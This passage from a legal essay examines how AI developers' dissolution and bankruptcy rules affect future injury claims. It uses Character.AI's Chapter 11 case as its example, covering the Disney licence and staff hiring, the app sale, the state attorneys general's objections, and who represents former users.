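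Suppose the developer in the code case dissolves on 1 March 2030 with $200 million left after paying its known debts. From its records, it estimates that faulty code will injure 40 patients over the next ten years, at a cost of $1 million each. It reserves $40 million and pays $160 million to its shareholders. If the code injures 100 patients, the reserve will be $60 million short.

An unpaid patient could then try to recover from the shareholders, but each would owe no more than a proportional share of her claim. A shareholder who owned 10% of the company and received $16 million would owe her at most $100,000. If a court had approved the reserve, shareholders would generally be safe from suits filed more than three years after dissolution. That period would end in March 2033, two years before the patient's injury.

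The words "on the facts it knows" weaken the duty most. A developer that never studied the long-term effects of its chatbot knows of few facts suggesting that anyone will fall ill, so it may need to reserve little. The victims of the 2033 attack have a better argument if the developer knew in 2030 that people were stripping the safeguards from its published model. A former chatbot user who falls ill at 40 would be outside the ten-year period whatever the developer knew.

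Delaware's rules also depend on the developer having money to reserve. A developer whose debts exceed its assets is more likely to end up in bankruptcy.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, the companion chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale* (The News International) reports that the company estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each. It is impossible to tell from that range whether the liabilities estimate included anything for injuries that have not yet appeared. The company had been worth $1 billion three years earlier, according to *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (Los Angeles Times).

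Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it blamed on legal expenses and the cost of computing power and AI staff, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Families had sued over suicides and other harm to children. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle several of these suits, and by October Character.AI had preliminary settlements with five families.

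Before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. The licence covers tools for building chatbots but not the existing app, the finished models or users' data. According to court filings reported in Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*, Disney insisted on completing the deal through bankruptcy because Character.AI's cash was shrinking and it faced legal risks. A draft order would leave Character.AI with its debts and lawsuits and declare that the deal was not a merger, according to *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

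Disney also hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees, including its former chief executive, Karandeep Anand. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* says Disney is expected to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the price of the licence. Character.AI's creditors have no claim on that money.

Attorneys general from 41 states argued that the hiring had made it harder for anyone else to bid. In November they asked the judge to stop the sale, saying that Disney had secured it before the bankruptcy began (Archer, 2026). But a company does not own its staff, and many might have left anyway. Character.AI's banker had approached 28 possible buyers before the filing. The National Law Review reports that they liked the product and its users, but the lawsuits and investigations put them off.

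On 4 November the court approved rules for the auction, according to Baruo's *Character Technologies Updates Chapter 11 Sale Process*. The judge let the sale process continue over the objections of the states and the US Trustee. He did not approve the legal releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, but left them for a possible later decision. If the releases cover only Character.AI's own claims against Disney and its former staff, *Purdue* does not bar them, because a bankrupt company may settle its own claims. If they also cover users' claims, the users would have to consent.

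A separate buyer, Smirks and Pangs, bid for the app. An affiliate of the investment firm Octave backed the new company, according to a court filing reported by Russ (2026). Smirks and Pangs first offered $10 million in cash and won with $24.7 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney's price stayed at $20 million. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million, about what Character.AI had been losing every five months.

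The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for Monday, 7 December. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the attorneys general and the privacy official appointed in the case asked for a seven-day delay. Neither sale had final approval at that point.

The bankruptcy does not stop states from seeking safety measures. Kentucky has sued Character.AI over children's safety, and Pennsylvania has sued over chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed medical professionals. Filing for bankruptcy automatically halts most lawsuits, but the National Law Review explains that governments can usually still enforce their regulations and obtain orders against harmful conduct. They cannot collect a money judgment from the company's assets outside the bankruptcy. A safety order could therefore protect children who use the app in the future,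 but it would not compensate those who have already used it.

The sale order also would not protect Disney if it built a new chatbot that injured someone, because that would be Disney's own conduct, as in *Motors Liquidation*. It is less certain whether the order could block a claim by a former Character.AI user who falls ill in 2032. That would depend partly on what notice she received and whether anyone represented her.

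### Who speaks for Character.AI's former users

Three participants in the case might seem to represent users who are not yet known to be injured, but none has that specific job.

An official committee represents unsecured creditors and has investigated the Disney deal. *Disney CTO Subpoenaed As Character.AI Sale Hearing Looms* (Zigterman, 2026) reports that the committee subpoenaed Anand. Under *Grossman's*, which applies in Delaware, a former user may already be an unsecured creditor without knowing it, so the committee arguably acts for her too. But it also acts for people who have bills and lawsuits now, and they have good reason to want the $44.7 million distributed soon.

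The consumer privacy ombudsman examines what a sale would do to users' personal data, and does not value future injury claims. The US Trustee sought the appointment because Character.AI's privacy policy let the company disclose user data if it was sold, but did not clearly let it sell the data (Crowell & Moring, *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The judge chose the narrower role that the company proposed over the broader one that the states wanted (Sullivan, *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*, 2026).

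The state attorneys general come closest to representing future claimants. CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case* reports that they have reserved the right to challenge any sale or plan that fails to protect consumers. Ryan's *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* quotes a statement in which Connecticut's William Tong called the app sale another way to "eviscerate legal liability". But the attorneys general enforce consumer and privacy laws on behalf of their states, and they are negotiating their own settlement with the company. They do not act as lawyers for particular people who may fall ill.

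Press coverage up to 3 December does not show whether the court has appointed a future claims representative or whether anyone has asked for one. Reporters following the auction might not have mentioned a request, so only the court's docket can settle the question. The law does not require an appointment in a case like this one, but *Takata* shows that a Delaware court can make one.

Such a representative would have little money to bargain over. The app sale as first proposed included information linked to about 2.1 million accounts belonging to US minors, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. If each account belongs to a different child, and the chatbots eventually make one in 1,000 of these children ill at a cost of $1 million each, the 2,100 claims would total $2.1 billion. Even if all the money from the two sales went to those who became ill,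 it would cover only about 2% of their losses. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, and nobody knows the true rate.

A representative might do more good by looking for money beyond the sale price. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, and it was later a defendant in Garcia's suit. Google can still pay large awards, and under *Purdue*, Character.AI's plan cannot release users' claims against Google unless the users consent. A representative could argue that a child's silence is not consent. She could also ask whether Character.AI passed any of Google's money to shareholders when it could not afford to, since state law often lets a bankruptcy estate challenge such payments for up to four years. Old insurance policies might also be worth keeping, if a court would hold that a slow psychiatric injury began while they were in force.

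The representative would also need to protect the evidence. Smirks and Pangs will not acquire the accounts or data of users under 18, which answers one of the states' main objections. But Character.AI might then close and delete those records. To preserve them, the court could order the company to leave a sealed copy with an independent custodian, who would show each user's conversations only to that user or to a court hearing the user's claim.
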